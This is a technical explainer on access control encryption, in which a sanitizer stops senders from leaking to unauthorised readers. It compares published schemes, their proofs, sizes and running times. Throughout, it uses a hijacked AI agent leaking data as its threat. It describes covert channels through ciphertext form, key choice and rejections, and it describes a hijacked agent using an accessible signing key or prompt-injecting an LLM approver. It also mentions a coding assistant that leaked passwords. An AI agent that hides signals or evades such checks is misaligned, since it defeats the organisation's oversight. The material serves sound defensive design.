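To enforce a policy with n roles, Damgård and colleagues run n copies of the scheme, one for each receiving role j, with separate secrets α<sub>j</sub> and x<sub>j</sub>. Receivers in role j get x<sub>j</sub>. Senders in role i get α<sub>j</sub> for every role j they may write to. The sanitizer gets every α<sub>j</sub>.

The keys are as follows, with the roles numbered as before from top secret (1) to public (3). Role 2 keeps α = 5 and x = 3 from the worked example, and the other numbers are made up for the eleven-element group.

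| Role | Encryption key | Decryption key |
|---|---|---|
| top secret | α<sub>1</sub> = 7 | x<sub>1</sub> = 4 |
| secret | α<sub>1</sub> = 7, α<sub>2</sub> = 5 | x<sub>2</sub> = 3 |
| public | α<sub>1</sub> = 7, α<sub>2</sub> = 5, α<sub>3</sub> = 9 | x<sub>3</sub> = 2 |

The public role has the largest encryption key, because it may write to everyone. An intern's encryption key consists of the same three values that the sanitizer uses. These values don't let the intern read anything secret, but the intern could help a secret-level agent leak information by giving it just one number, α<sub>3</sub>.

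Suppose an agent cleared for secret wants to send the message 13. Its ciphertext has three blocks of four elements. In the blocks for top secret and secret, it encrypts 13 properly. It has no α<sub>3</sub>, so it fills the public block with four random group elements. Leaving that block empty would show the sanitizer which role had sent the message. The sanitizer processes every block with the matching α<sub>j</sub> and with new random exponents each time, and publishes three pairs:

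| Reader | Block from the agent | Published pair | What the reader decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| top secret | (4, 16, 8, 3) | (18, 6) | 13, the message |
| secret | (16, 18, 18, 8) | (12, 16) | 13, the message |
| public | (3, 12, 2, 16) | (2, 18) | 16, a random element |

Each reader has the key to only one of the three pairs. The public reader gets 16 and can't tell from the arithmetic that it is noise, so real messages would need a recognisable format.

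Instead of filling the public block with random elements, a hijacked agent could put the salary list there, encrypted correctly under the public reader's h, with a guess at α<sub>3</sub>. As in the earlier example, the guess would be wrong and the public reader would get a random element.

In a group of realistic size, the sanitizer can't tell the genuine blocks from the random one, so it enforces the policy without learning whether it has delivered a message or destroyed it. It knows all three α values, but recognising a genuine pass also requires either x<sub>j</sub> or the sender's random exponent. Under DDH, all four elements of a genuine block look random to anyone who has neither. This also gives the no-read rule, because any honest ciphertext looks like random elements to everyone without the decryption key and so can't reveal the message or the sender to them.

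The scheme needs one block for every role, which becomes expensive when there are many.

### Why the no-write rule holds

The proof for the single-role scheme has to cover two kinds of adversary. The rule doesn't apply to an adversary who had both α and x in time.

**The adversary has α but never gets x.** In this case, a permitted sender tries to signal to someone who may not read. The sanitizer multiplies the outgoing pair by g<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> and h<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup>, using a new s<sub>2</sub> that only it knows. Under DDH, the adversary can't tell h<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> from an independent random element. If h<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup> were such an element, both published elements would be uniformly random and carry no information from the sender. So an adversary who could find a signal in the real output could also break DDH.

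**The adversary has x, and gets α only after it has sent its ciphertext, if at all.** This is a forbidden sender working with a genuine receiver. DDH can't help here, because the receiver can decrypt. The proof instead shows that the output is random in the strict sense. Every group element is a power of g, so the adversary's ciphertext, however strange, has the form (g<sup>δ<sub>0</sub></sup>, g<sup>δ<sub>1</sub></sup>, g<sup>δ<sub>2</sub></sup>, g<sup>δ<sub>3</sub></sup>). The sanitizer publishes (g<sup>γ<sub>0</sub></sup>, g<sup>γ<sub>1</sub></sup>), where, modulo q,

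γ<sub>0</sub> = δ<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>0</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>

γ<sub>1</sub> = δ<sub>3</sub> + s<sub>1</sub>(δ<sub>1</sub> − α) + s<sub>2</sub>x

These are two linear equations in the two unknowns s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>. When α ≠ δ<sub>1</sub> − xδ<sub>0</sub>, each possible output comes from exactly one choice of s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>. The sanitizer picks s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> uniformly, so every output is then equally likely, whatever the ciphertext was. In the example with the wrong guess, the 121 choices of s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> lead to the 121 possible pairs, one each. With the right value of α, the same choices lead to only 11 pairs, all of which decrypt to 13.

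The exception, α = δ<sub>1</sub> − xδ<sub>0</sub>, occurs exactly when c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> encrypt g<sup>α</sup>, so the adversary would have to guess α. Nothing it has seen depends on α, because the public parameters don't contain α and it cancels out of honest senders' published ciphertexts. The challenger could equally well choose α after the ciphertext arrives, so the chance of a correct guess is 1/q. This part of the proof holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Learning α afterwards doesn't help, because the output was already independent of the ciphertext.

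For many roles, the proof goes block by block. If the policy permits no sender-receiver pair in the coalition, then for each block the coalition lacks either the decryption key or, at the time of sending, the encryption key. A coalition of the secret-level agent and the intern has α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> but not x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>, and it has x<sub>3</sub> but not α<sub>3</sub>. The proof starts from a published encryption of a random message and replaces its blocks one at a time with the sanitized blocks of the coalition's own ciphertext. If each replacement makes only a negligible difference to what the coalition can detect, then all n replacements together also make only a negligible difference.

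The random message must be the same in every block the sender may write to. In the original game, however, the challenger picks that message secretly, so whoever builds the mixed ciphertext doesn't know what to put in the remaining blocks. Damgård and colleagues solve this with a variant of the game in which the adversary supplies the message, and they prove the two versions equivalent for any scheme that meets the no-read rule.

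### If the assumption fails

If someone learned to compute discrete logarithms in the chosen group, only one of the two parts of the proof would still hold. The public block would still be noise, because its protection doesn't depend on DDH. But the intern could compute x<sub>2</sub> from the public value h<sub>2</sub>, just as anyone can look up 8 in the table of powers and find 3. The intern could then decrypt the block the agent is allowed to use and read everything the agent writes to its secret-level colleagues, including any old messages the intern had stored.

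The choice of group is now in question. Many current systems use elliptic curves, whose points form groups suitable for ElGamal. In early December 2026, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid, declined to name the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat.

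The US National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of sensitive government systems to check for, among other things, elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are both large. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes this as a sign that the popular 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and adds that P-384 might do for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Anyone building the 2016 scheme today would be wise to use the larger curves either way, since the scheme works in any group where DDH holds.

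Damgård and colleagues also give a version that needs no elliptic curve. It uses Paillier encryption, which is secure only if nobody can factor a large number N. Paillier encryption adds messages instead of multiplying them as ElGamal does. If a sender guesses α wrongly, the sanitizer adds a random multiple of the error to the message.

A large quantum computer could break both versions by using Shor's algorithm to factor N and compute discrete logarithms. The NSA wants operators to move to encryption that resists such machines, and the new standard for exchanging keys is based on lattice problems. Lattice ciphertexts contain deliberate noise, which grows whenever someone computes on them, and too much noise makes decryption fail. The 2016 paper left a practical lattice-based ACE as an open problem, because a dishonest sender can apparently always add just enough noise for the sanitizer's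 own processing to cause a failure. The sender could then use these failures as a signal. Wang, Wong and Chow have since built an ACE scheme from lattices, according to *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption*, but with a different method from the one described here.

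## Schemes for many roles and what they cost

In the basic scheme, every encrypted message contains four group elements for each role in the system, including the roles that can't read it. With three clearance levels, that makes 12 elements. If a company gives each of 1,000 employees and agents a separate role, each message has 4,000 elements, or about 132 kB at 33 bytes each, the usual size of a compressed point on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The text itself can be at most 31 bytes long, because it has to fit into one group element.

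Cryptographers often measure this growth against the length of an identity. An identity of n bits can name 2<sup>n</sup> roles, so a ciphertext that grows linearly with the number of roles grows exponentially with n, doubling with each added bit. At 20 bits, enough for about a million roles, the ciphertext of a 31-byte message is 138 MB.

The sender has to fill every block to hide its role. The sanitizer uses a different secret α<sub>j</sub> for each role, so processing a single block would require revealing which role it belonged to.

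In a more obvious design with short ciphertexts, the sender encrypts with the receiver's public key and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it may write to that receiver. The sanitizer then removes the proof and re-randomises the rest. Damgård and colleagues considered this design but saw that the sanitizer would need the receiver's public key to re-randomise the ciphertext, and the key would reveal who the receiver is. Fuchsbauer and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem in 2017.

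### Equality policies

These schemes start with the policy in which role i may write to role j only if i = j. A consultancy could use it to keep its clients' information separate. An agent working for client 17 would hold encryption key 17 and could write only to people with decryption key 17.

The key authority picks a secret exponent dk for each role and computes pk = g<sup>dk</sup>. Receivers get dk, and senders get pk with the authority's signature on it. A message then goes through three steps.

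1. **Encrypt.** The sender picks random exponents r and s and computes
 (d<sub>0</sub>, d<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>) = (g<sup>r</sup>, pk<sup>r</sup>, g<sup>s</sup>, pk<sup>s</sup>·m).
 It adds a zero-knowledge proof that c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub>, like the other two elements, come from a key the authority has signed. The proof doesn't reveal which key.
2. **Sanitize.** The sanitizer checks the proof and discards it, picks a random exponent t, and publishes (d<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup>·c<sub>0</sub>, d<sub>1</sub><sup>t</sup>·c<sub>1</sub>).
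3. **Decrypt.** The receiver raises the first element to the power dk and divides the second element by the result.

The elements d<sub>0</sub> and d<sub>1</sub> encrypt the number 1 under the same key as the message. Multiplying them in changes the randomness but not the message, and the sanitizer can do it without knowing the key.

In the eleven-element group modulo 23, let dk = 3, so pk = 8, and let m = 13, r = 4 and s = 6. The sender computes (16, 2, 18, 8). With t = 2, the sanitizer publishes (16<sup>2</sup> × 18, 2<sup>2</sup> × 8) = (8, 9). The receiver computes 8<sup>3</sup> = 6 and divides 9 by 6 to recover m = 13.

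As in the basic scheme, a leaker could try to get its own choice of c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> past the sanitizer unchanged, here by setting d<sub>0</sub> and d<sub>1</sub> to 1. The sanitizer therefore publishes two random elements whenever d<sub>0</sub> or d<sub>1</sub> is 1.

The no-write rule holds because a leaker has to encrypt under a key the authority signed. If the leaker uses any other key, such as one the accomplice made up, it can't produce a valid proof and the sanitizer rejects the message. If nobody can forge the authority's signature, the signed key must be one the leaker's coalition received for sending, and the policy then doesn't allow the coalition to have the matching decryption key. Without the decryption key, the published pair looks random to the coalition under DDH.

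The proofs take up most of the ciphertext, so Fuchsbauer and colleagues also give a version without them, which uses signatures on equivalence classes. The authority signs the pair (g, pk), and anyone who has this signature can convert it into one on (g<sup>r</sup>, pk<sup>r</sup>) for any nonzero r, but not into one on any other pair. In the example, the signature can be converted only for pairs whose second element is the cube of the first, such as (4, 18) or (16, 2). These pairs are exactly the encryptions of 1 under that key, so the sender can attach a converted signature to d<sub>0</sub> and d<sub>1</sub> instead of a proof. The converted signature looks like a new one, so it doesn't reveal which key the authority originally signed.

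All these versions use two groups, G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub>, and a pairing, which is a function that takes one element from each group and lets anyone check certain relations between the elements' secret exponents. The byte counts below assume BLS12-381, a common curve for pairings, on which an element takes 48 bytes in G<sub>1</sub> and 96 in G<sub>2</sub>.

| Version | Encryption key | Ciphertext from the sender | Size on BLS12-381 | Security proof |
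|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 7 G<sub>1</sub> + 1 G<sub>2</sub> | 34 G<sub>1</sub> + 16 G<sub>2</sub> | 3,168 bytes | DDH in both groups |
| Proofs, shorter signatures | 3 G<sub>1</sub> + 1 G<sub>2</sub> | 20 G<sub>1</sub> + 14 G<sub>2</sub> | 2,304 bytes | generic group model |
| Signatures on equivalence classes | 3 G<sub>1</sub> + 1 G<sub>2</sub> | 6 G<sub>1</sub> + 1 G<sub>2</sub> | 384 bytes | generic group model |

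In every version, the decryption key is a single exponent and the sanitizer publishes two elements of G<sub>1</sub>, or 96 bytes. The generic group model covers only attackers who multiply elements and apply the pairing, without using the elements' representation as bits. Real attackers can also use that representation, so the shortest ciphertexts come with a weaker assurance of security.

### From equality to no write-down

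To enforce other policies, the authority gives each role a set of equality keys. A sender encrypts the message under all of its keys, and a receiver can read it if the receiver's set overlaps the sender's. The hard part is finding small sets that overlap exactly when the policy allows the message.

For ranked roles, Fuchsbauer and colleagues use the beginnings of binary numbers. Suppose there are eight clearance levels, from 000 (most secret) to 111 (public). A receiver at level 011 may read from levels 011 to 111. These are 011 itself and the four levels that begin with 1, so the receiver needs just two decryption keys, labelled "011" and "1". A sender gets an encryption key for every beginning of its own number:

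| Sender's level | Sender's keys | Key shared with receiver 011 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1, 10, 101 | 1 |
| 011 | 0, 01, 011 | 011 |
| 010 | 0, 01, 010 | none |

The sender at 010 has a higher secrecy level than the receiver, so the policy forbids the message, and the receiver has no matching key. Doubling the number of levels gives each sender only one more key.

The same method works for any interval, such as a reader who may receive only from levels 2 to 6. An interval can need two keys of the same length, so the ciphertext has 2n parts. Each key works only in a fixed position, so the receiver doesn't have to try every key on every part. Messages also need a recognisable format, such as ten zero bytes at the end, which takes up part of the 31 bytes.

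Ignoring that loss, the two schemes need roughly this much data from the sender for every 31 bytes of text:

| Roles | Basic scheme (2016) | Intervals, with equivalence-class signatures (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 kB | 1.5 kB |
| 32 | 4.2 kB | 3.8 kB |
| 1,000 | 132 kB | 7.7 kB |
| 1,000,000 | 132 MB | 15 kB |

The older scheme is more efficient for three clearance levels. The newer one becomes more efficient at about thirty roles, but only for policies with a suitable structure. A company whose permissions form an irregular table, with exceptions for particular people and projects, would need a more general scheme.

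### Arbitrary policies

A second scheme in the 2016 paper by Damgård and colleagues can enforce any policy, and its ciphertexts grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of roles. It uses functional encryption, in which each key reveals only the value of a particular function of the encrypted data. The sender encrypts the message, its role and a short code that it computes from the message with its encryption key. The sanitizer's key reveals only whether the code is valid. A receiver's key reveals the message if the policy allows the sender to write to that receiver.

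The sanitizer also has to remove any signal hidden in the ciphertext, which consists of two encryptions of the same data and a proof that they match. It re-randomises both encryptions and replaces the proof with its own proof that it saw a valid one. At the time, the only known way to build this kind of functional encryption was indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of equal size it came from. Fuchsbauer and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the scheme was not practically useful. Later that year, Kim and Wu achieved similar growth without obfuscation.

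Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Access Control Encryption Based on LWE*, addressed the lattice problem that the 2016 paper left open. In learning with errors (LWE), an attacker has to recover secret numbers from linear equations whose results are all slightly wrong. Tan and colleagues found that not every LWE encryption scheme can be used for ACE, and that the sanitizer's random number has to meet a stricter condition for the scheme to be secure and correct. The modulus also has to grow faster than any polynomial in the security parameter, which probably lets the sanitizer hide a sender's noise under much larger noise of its own without making decryption fail. As Kim and Wu point out, the scheme follows the basic design of 2016, so it still needs a block for every role.

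*Cross-Domain Access Control Encryption* (Wang and Chow, 2021) supports any policy with constant-size ciphertexts, so adding a role doesn't make messages longer. A receiver's decryption key grows with the number of senders the receiver may receive messages from. Separate authorities issue the keys for senders and receivers, which suits two companies that don't want to manage each other's staff. The lattice-based scheme of Wang, Wong and Chow also has constant-size ciphertexts.

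Wang and Chow's scheme achieves this with less privacy, because it leaves the recipients' identities visible. *Cross-Domain Attribute-Based Access Control Encryption* (Sedaghat and Preneel, 2021) reduces the problem by using attributes. An encryption key might carry the attributes "finance" and "manager", and anyone who has both can read messages encrypted with it. The number of group elements in the keys and ciphertexts doesn't depend on the number of users or attributes.

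But the required attributes are still visible, and the sanitizer can't change them. Sedaghat and Preneel therefore use a weaker no-write rule, which doesn't cover information in the parts of a ciphertext that stay fixed. An agent with 16 encryption keys for different sets of attributes could signal four bits per message by choosing which key to use.

Unlike all of these schemes, the one in *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* doesn't assume any limit on the attacker's computing power. For one sender and one receiver, the message is a list of L numbers from a finite field. The sender multiplies it by a secret matrix K<sub>E</sub>, the sanitizer multiplies the result by K<sub>R</sub>, and the receiver multiplies that by K<sub>D</sub>. The authority chooses the matrices at random such that K<sub>D</sub>K<sub>R</sub>K<sub>E</sub> is the identity matrix, so the receiver gets the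 original list back.

If all three matrices were square, the sender and receiver could pool their keys, compute K<sub>R</sub> and cancel it in advance, and so send readable text to everyone. To prevent this, the scheme uses ciphertexts of more than 2L numbers and a sanitizer matrix too large for the other two to determine. For a message of 10,000 bytes, sent in one piece with one byte per number, K<sub>E</sub> would take up over 200 MB and K<sub>R</sub> over 400 MB. The security definition also covers only one message, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could learn the keys from enough examples, so an agent that writes all day would probably need a constant supply of new keys.

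For N roles, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Policies | Ciphertext size | Keys | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damgård and colleagues, basic | any | grows with N | encryption key has up to N secrets | DDH or Paillier |
| Damgård and colleagues, second scheme | any | polylogarithmic in N | short encryption key | obfuscation |
| Fuchsbauer and colleagues | equality, ranks, intervals | constant for equality, otherwise grows with log N | same as ciphertext | pairings |
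| Tan and colleagues | any | grows with N | as in the basic scheme | LWE |
| Kim and Wu | any | polylogarithmic in N | short encryption key | DDH, RSA and LWE |
| Wang and Chow | any | constant | decryption key grows with permitted senders | pairings |
| Wang, Wong and Chow | any | constant | decryption key grows with permitted senders | lattices |
| Sedaghat and Preneel | required attributes | constant | constant | pairings |
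| *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* | any | over twice the message, for one pair | grow with the square of the message length, for one pair | none |

A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would also break the schemes that rely on RSA or pairings. It would not break the unconditional scheme or, as far as anyone knows, the schemes based only on lattices.

### Measured running times

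Few people have implemented ACE. In 2021, Sedaghat and Preneel knew of only one earlier implementation, by Wang and Chow. They compared it with their own on a 2.6 GHz Intel Core i7 processor, using the Python library Charm. With 1,000 attributes or users, encryption took about 15 ms in their scheme and 18 ms in Wang and Chow's, and decryption took 45 ms and 60 ms. The ciphertexts were about 1.0 kB and 1.4 kB. A variant with more flexible attribute rules took 2 seconds to encrypt and 8 seconds to decrypt.

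These times are probably too low for a system built today, because the curve was small by current standards. The graphs also leave out sanitizing time, which matters most in a large organisation because one sanitizer handles everybody's messages.

*Sanitizable Cross-domain Access Control with Policy-driven Dynamic Authorization* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that lets recipients pass data on to other people under conditions the sender attaches. The sanitizer performs 34 exponentiations and six pairings for a ciphertext with one condition. The sender's work grows with the number of recipients, and in the paper's plots, encrypting for 50 to 250 recipients takes seconds.

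### The cost of an agent's message

Suppose an agent sends 10 kB of text, about 1,600 words, through the basic scheme with three roles. At 31 bytes per group element, the text fills 323 elements, and each needs three blocks of four elements. The agent therefore sends 3,876 elements, or about 128 kB, roughly thirteen times the size of the text, and the sanitizer publishes half as much as the agent sends.

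The sanitizer also performs four exponentiations per block. If each takes 0.1 ms, a plausible figure for a modern processor, processing the message takes about 0.4 seconds. That would be acceptable for an occasional email, but a 10 MB attachment would grow to 128 MB and take more than six minutes. A larger curve would hardly change the amount of data, because each element would also carry more text, but processing would take longer.

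### Why a fast cipher breaks the no-write rule

Ordinary encryption software avoids such overhead with hybrid encryption. It picks a short random key, encrypts this key with the slow public-key method, and encrypts the data with a fast cipher such as AES. With ACE, the sender would encrypt the short key in the usual blocks and attach the AES ciphertext.

The sanitizer can re-randomise the blocks but not the AES part, because it doesn't have the key. If it passes the AES part on unchanged, the no-write rule fails. A hijacked agent can put the salary list there in plain text, or encrypt it with a key it shares with an accomplice, who ignores the ACE blocks and reads the AES part. In the no-write game, the adversary would check whether its own AES part came back, and would win almost every time.

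Checking that the attachment looks like AES output wouldn't help, since data encrypted with the accomplice's key looks the same. A proof that the agent used the right key wouldn't help either, because the agent could still vary the random choices until the attachment carried a signal. The sanitizer has to change every part of the message that the agent controls.

The published schemes don't seem to solve this. Sun and colleagues used AES keys to encrypt medical images in their tests, but the computation they report for sanitizing doesn't depend on the amount of data, which suggests that the sanitizer doesn't process the encrypted images.

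A repair does look possible for the basic scheme. The sanitizer could put a second layer of AES around the attachment, using a key derived from a new random group element k. It would then publish an extra pair for each role:

(c<sub>0</sub><sup>s<sub>3</sub></sup>·g<sup>s<sub>4</sub></sup>, (g<sup>−α</sup>c<sub>1</sub>)<sup>s<sub>3</sub></sup>·h<sup>s<sub>4</sub></sup>·k),

where c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> are the sender's pass for that role, and s<sub>3</sub> and s<sub>4</sub> are new random exponents. If the pass is genuine, the receiver recovers k and removes the outer layer, then uses the sender's key to remove the inner one. If the pass is false, the receiver gets k multiplied by a random element, so the attachment remains noise. The sanitizer still can't read the data, because the sender's own layer stays in place.

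This is inferred from the basic scheme by the same reasoning, and it would need a full proof before anyone relied on it. If it holds, a 10 kB message with three roles would need only about 400 extra bytes on the way to the sanitizer and the same number on the way out.

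## Rules on what a message may contain

All the schemes compared so far use only the sender's role to decide who can read a message. If a company's agent has read something secret, the company must either forbid it to write to the public at all or allow this and give up control over what it writes. Kim and Wu's 2017 scheme can also test the message itself, and the sanitizer still can't read it.

### A sanitizer that re-encrypts

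The scheme starts from predicate encryption, in which a ciphertext contains a message and a hidden attribute, and each decryption key contains a yes-or-no test on attributes. The key opens the ciphertext if the attribute passes the test. Otherwise, the key's holder learns neither the message nor the attribute. Predicate encryption alone is enough to enforce the no-read rule if the sender uses its role i as the attribute and the authority gives receiver j a key that tests whether P(i,j) = 1.

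It does not help enforce the no-write rule, because a leaker could claim any role or skip the encryption altogether. Someone has to check the claimed role and make a new ciphertext without learning what is in the old one. Kim and Wu do this with a kind of functional encryption in which a key's function can make random choices, so its output can be a fresh encryption. A message then goes through three steps.

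1. **Encrypt.** The sender's encryption key contains its role i and the authority's signature σ on i. The sender encrypts (i, σ, m) with functional encryption.
2. **Sanitize.** The sanitizer has a single key, for a function F. If σ is a valid signature on i, F outputs a new predicate encryption of m with attribute i. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.
3. **Decrypt.** Receiver j opens the new ciphertext if P(i,j) = 1 and gets ⊥ if not.

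The sanitizer never learns the role or the message, because its key gives it only the output of F, which is again a ciphertext.

The signature stops an agent from posing as another role. Any ciphertext a dishonest coalition submits either fails the check or contains a role for which the coalition has a signature. If that role may not write to any of the coalition's receivers, the receivers can't decrypt the new ciphertext with any of their keys or tell it from an encryption of a random message.

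Kim and Wu can avoid obfuscation because they give a functional key only to the sanitizer. The functional encryption schemes they could build from standard assumptions stay secure only if the authority limits the number of keys in advance. The sanitizer's single key is within any such limit, and the receivers' predicate keys don't count towards it.

The sanitizer's key has to stay secret, and Kim and Wu leave a version with a public key as an open problem. One likely reason is that, in the functional encryption they build on, F's random choices come from two shares, one in the sender's ciphertext and one in the sanitizer's key. An agent that stole the sanitizer's key could therefore compute the published ciphertext in advance, and retry until the result carried a signal. The same design suggests that sanitizing a ciphertext twice would give the same output, so a real sanitizer should probably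 discard repeats.

### Adding a test on the message

To control content, the authority issues an encryption key for a role i together with a rule τ, where τ(m) is 1 if the sender may send the message m and 0 otherwise. The authority signs the pair (i, τ) with a signature σ, and the sender encrypts (i, τ, σ, m). F now makes a new encryption only if σ is valid and τ(m) = 1. In the paper's example, a sender may write to anyone with top-secret clearance, but only if both the sender and a supervisor have signed the message.

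The no-read and no-write rules do not restrict what a message contains, so Kim and Wu add a third game, called soundness. The adversary collects encryption keys with rules of its choice, and any decryption keys it wants. It then submits a ciphertext and names a receiver. It wins if the receiver gets a message that breaks every rule under which the adversary could write to that receiver. In their scheme, the adversary's chance of winning is negligible.

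An agent with two keys can send whatever either rule allows. Suppose its new key permits only signed messages, but it still has an old key that permits any text under 200 characters. It can then send short messages, such as a password, without a signature. Borrowing a less restrictive key from another agent has the same effect.

Soundness restricts only what the receiver decrypts, so a scheme could meet the definition and still let an agent hide a signal in the form of the ciphertext. Kim and Wu's scheme should prevent this too, because F encrypts the message afresh with random choices the agent doesn't control. Only the text that passed the test, and perhaps the sender's role, gets through.

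A company could use the extension to let an agent with secret clearance declassify text in a controlled way. It would create an extra role, "release", that may write to the public, and give the agent a key for that role with the rule that a human must have signed the text. The agent and a public reader would then be a permitted pair, so the no-write rule would no longer apply between them. Only soundness and the judgement of the person who signs would protect the company.

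Content rules also make rejections more common. If an accomplice can see that the sanitizer rejected a message, the agent can send one bit at a time by choosing whether to break the rule. Kim and Wu's no-write game seems to have a gap here. An adversary can submit nonsense, which gives a rejection if the game's coin lands heads and a ciphertext if it lands tails, so it always knows how the coin fell. Instead of rejecting, F could encrypt a random message under a role that nobody may read, which might repair this in the spirit of the 2016 schemes.

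### Rules for receivers

Kim and Wu also show that the authority can put a separate policy into each decryption key when it issues the key, instead of fixing the policy at setup. A new colleague could join with permission to read from three particular agents without anyone changing the agents' keys. Withdrawing a permission is harder. The authority can issue a narrower key, but a dishonest receiver will keep the old one, which still works. The company would probably have to move the agent to a new role that the old key doesn't cover.

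In another extension, a receiver learns only part of a message. An analyst with secret clearance might see only the metadata, such as who wrote the message and when, while a colleague with top-secret clearance reads everything. A company could use this to give its security team a key that reveals only whether an agent's message contains a customer number. The receivers then need functional keys, so under standard assumptions the no-read rule again holds only if the number of dishonest receivers stays within a limit that the authority fixes in advance.

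Kim and Wu give no running times for this, but it would probably be very slow because F has to verify a signature and produce a ciphertext inside functional encryption.

### Tests that a circuit can run

The rule τ has to take the form of a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. A circuit can't repeat a step until some condition is met. Its designer has to write out every repetition up to the maximum, and every branch costs its full price even if a particular message doesn't need it. Several useful tests still fit:

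| Test | What the circuit computes | Possible use for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Length | whether the text is under a limit | status reports |
| Format | whether each position holds an allowed character, or a number lies in a range | order forms, dates, amounts |
| Approved replies | whether the text equals an entry on a list | standard answers to customers |
| Forbidden patterns | whether a given string or digit pattern occurs anywhere | passport numbers copied by mistake |
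| Signature | whether an approver signed exactly this text | anything else |

The strictest of these rules allows only replies from an approved list, though an agent can still convey a few bits of information through its choice of reply. This suits an agent with a narrow job, such as confirming bookings. An agent that writes free text needs a looser rule, and a ban on certain patterns is much looser. Such a ban might have stopped the coding assistant that leaked live passwords, if the passwords had a recognisable format. It wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from spelling out the digits or writing them backwards.

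A company would most like a rule that a message contains nothing confidential, but no circuit can check this from the message alone. The number 84,000 may be a colleague's salary or the population of a town, depending on where the agent got it, and τ takes only the text as input.

A language model could in principle act as the judge, because its computation also consists of simple operations and so could serve as the circuit. However, it would be slow. The nearest measurements come from zero-knowledge proofs that a model ran correctly. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, puts the state of the art at about 15 minutes for one run of a small model, with 13 billion parameters. Functional encryption would probably be slower still. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) also points out that such a proof shows only that the model did its computation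 correctly, not that its answer is right, so a judge could miss a disguised password and the proof would still be valid.

### Approval by signature

If a rule requires a signature, an approver decides, by any method, whether the text may go out, and the circuit only has to verify the signature. A person who needs 30 seconds per message would spend 100 minutes a day reviewing 200 messages from an agent, so a company would probably reserve human approval for messages that cross a clearance level.

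The agent must have no access to the approver's signing key. If the key is in a file the agent can open, or in a variable on the same computer, a hijacked agent can sign the salary list itself. The rule then gives τ(m) = 1, and soundness doesn't help because the signature is valid. A service that signs whatever the agent submits has the same problem. The key should therefore be on a separate machine or a device the approver holds, and the approver must see the exact text that will go out instead of the agent's summary.

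A second AI system could approve messages faster than a person, but its input is text that the agent wrote. If the approving system is also a language model, a hijacked agent can put a prompt injection into the message. Prompt injection doesn't work on a simple program with a list of checks, but disguised data can get past it, as it can with a pattern test.

The agent could also reuse an approval. For example, it could do a lot of damage by attaching an approval for "Yes, go ahead" to a different conversation a week later. The signature should therefore cover the recipient, the occasion and an expiry date as well as the text. F can check that these details are present, but it processes one ciphertext at a time and has no memory or clock, so the receiver has to reject approvals that have expired or already been used.

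The authority must also control the rules. Gopalakrishna explains why for a system in which agents prove that orders stay under a spending cap. If agents could write their own rules, a hijacked agent would register a cap so high that every order passed. A governance team therefore signs each rule, and the software verifies the signature every time it reads the rule. Kim and Wu's signature on (i, τ) serves the same purpose.

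### Proving that encrypted traffic obeys a rule

In another line of research, the sender checks the message and proves the result. This work grew out of a dispute about middleboxes, network devices that inspect passing traffic. APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022) explains that network operators resisted the encryption of DNS queries, which computers use to look up website addresses, because it stopped them from filtering domains or scanning for malware.

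*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the middlebox send each client its rules and that the client attach a zero-knowledge proof to its encrypted traffic. The proof shows that the ciphertext decrypts to some text under the connection's key, that a certain piece of this text is the part the rule applies to, and that this piece obeys the rule. The middlebox verifies the proof and forwards the ciphertext.

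TLS 1.3, the usual protocol for encrypted web traffic, doesn't guarantee that a ciphertext has only one possible decryption. A dishonest client could encrypt a forbidden text, then use a different key to decrypt the ciphertext to a harmless text and base its proof on that. The client must therefore also prove that its key came from the handshake, the opening exchange in which it and the server agreed on a key.

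In the 2022 tests, this proof took about 14 seconds at the start of a connection and 3 to 8 seconds for each later packet. *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024) made the method much faster, partly by doing some of the work in advance. The cipher in its tests combines the text with a stream of random-looking bytes that doesn't depend on the text, so the client can prove that it made this stream correctly before it has anything to send.

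They also found a cheaper way to search for patterns. The cost of a proof depends mainly on the number of equations, or constraints, in the circuit. To test whether a number x is zero, the circuit uses two constraints, with arithmetic modulo a large prime:

y·x = 0 and W·x = 1 − y.

If x is 0, the second constraint forces y to be 1. If x is anything else, the first forces y to be 0, and the prover satisfies the second by setting W = 1/x. So y tells whether x is zero. To compare two characters, the circuit applies this test to the difference between their codes. Searching for a word of k characters in this way costs about 3k constraints at every position in the text. Zhang and colleagues instead combine all the differences into one number,

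x = Σ 256<sup>i</sup>·(T<sub>i</sub> − S<sub>i</sub>),

where T<sub>i</sub> and S<sub>i</sub> are the character codes of the text and the word. This sum is zero only if every character matches, so a single test does for the whole word. With their 255-bit prime it works for words of up to 31 characters. A search for "passport" then takes 2 constraints per position instead of 24.

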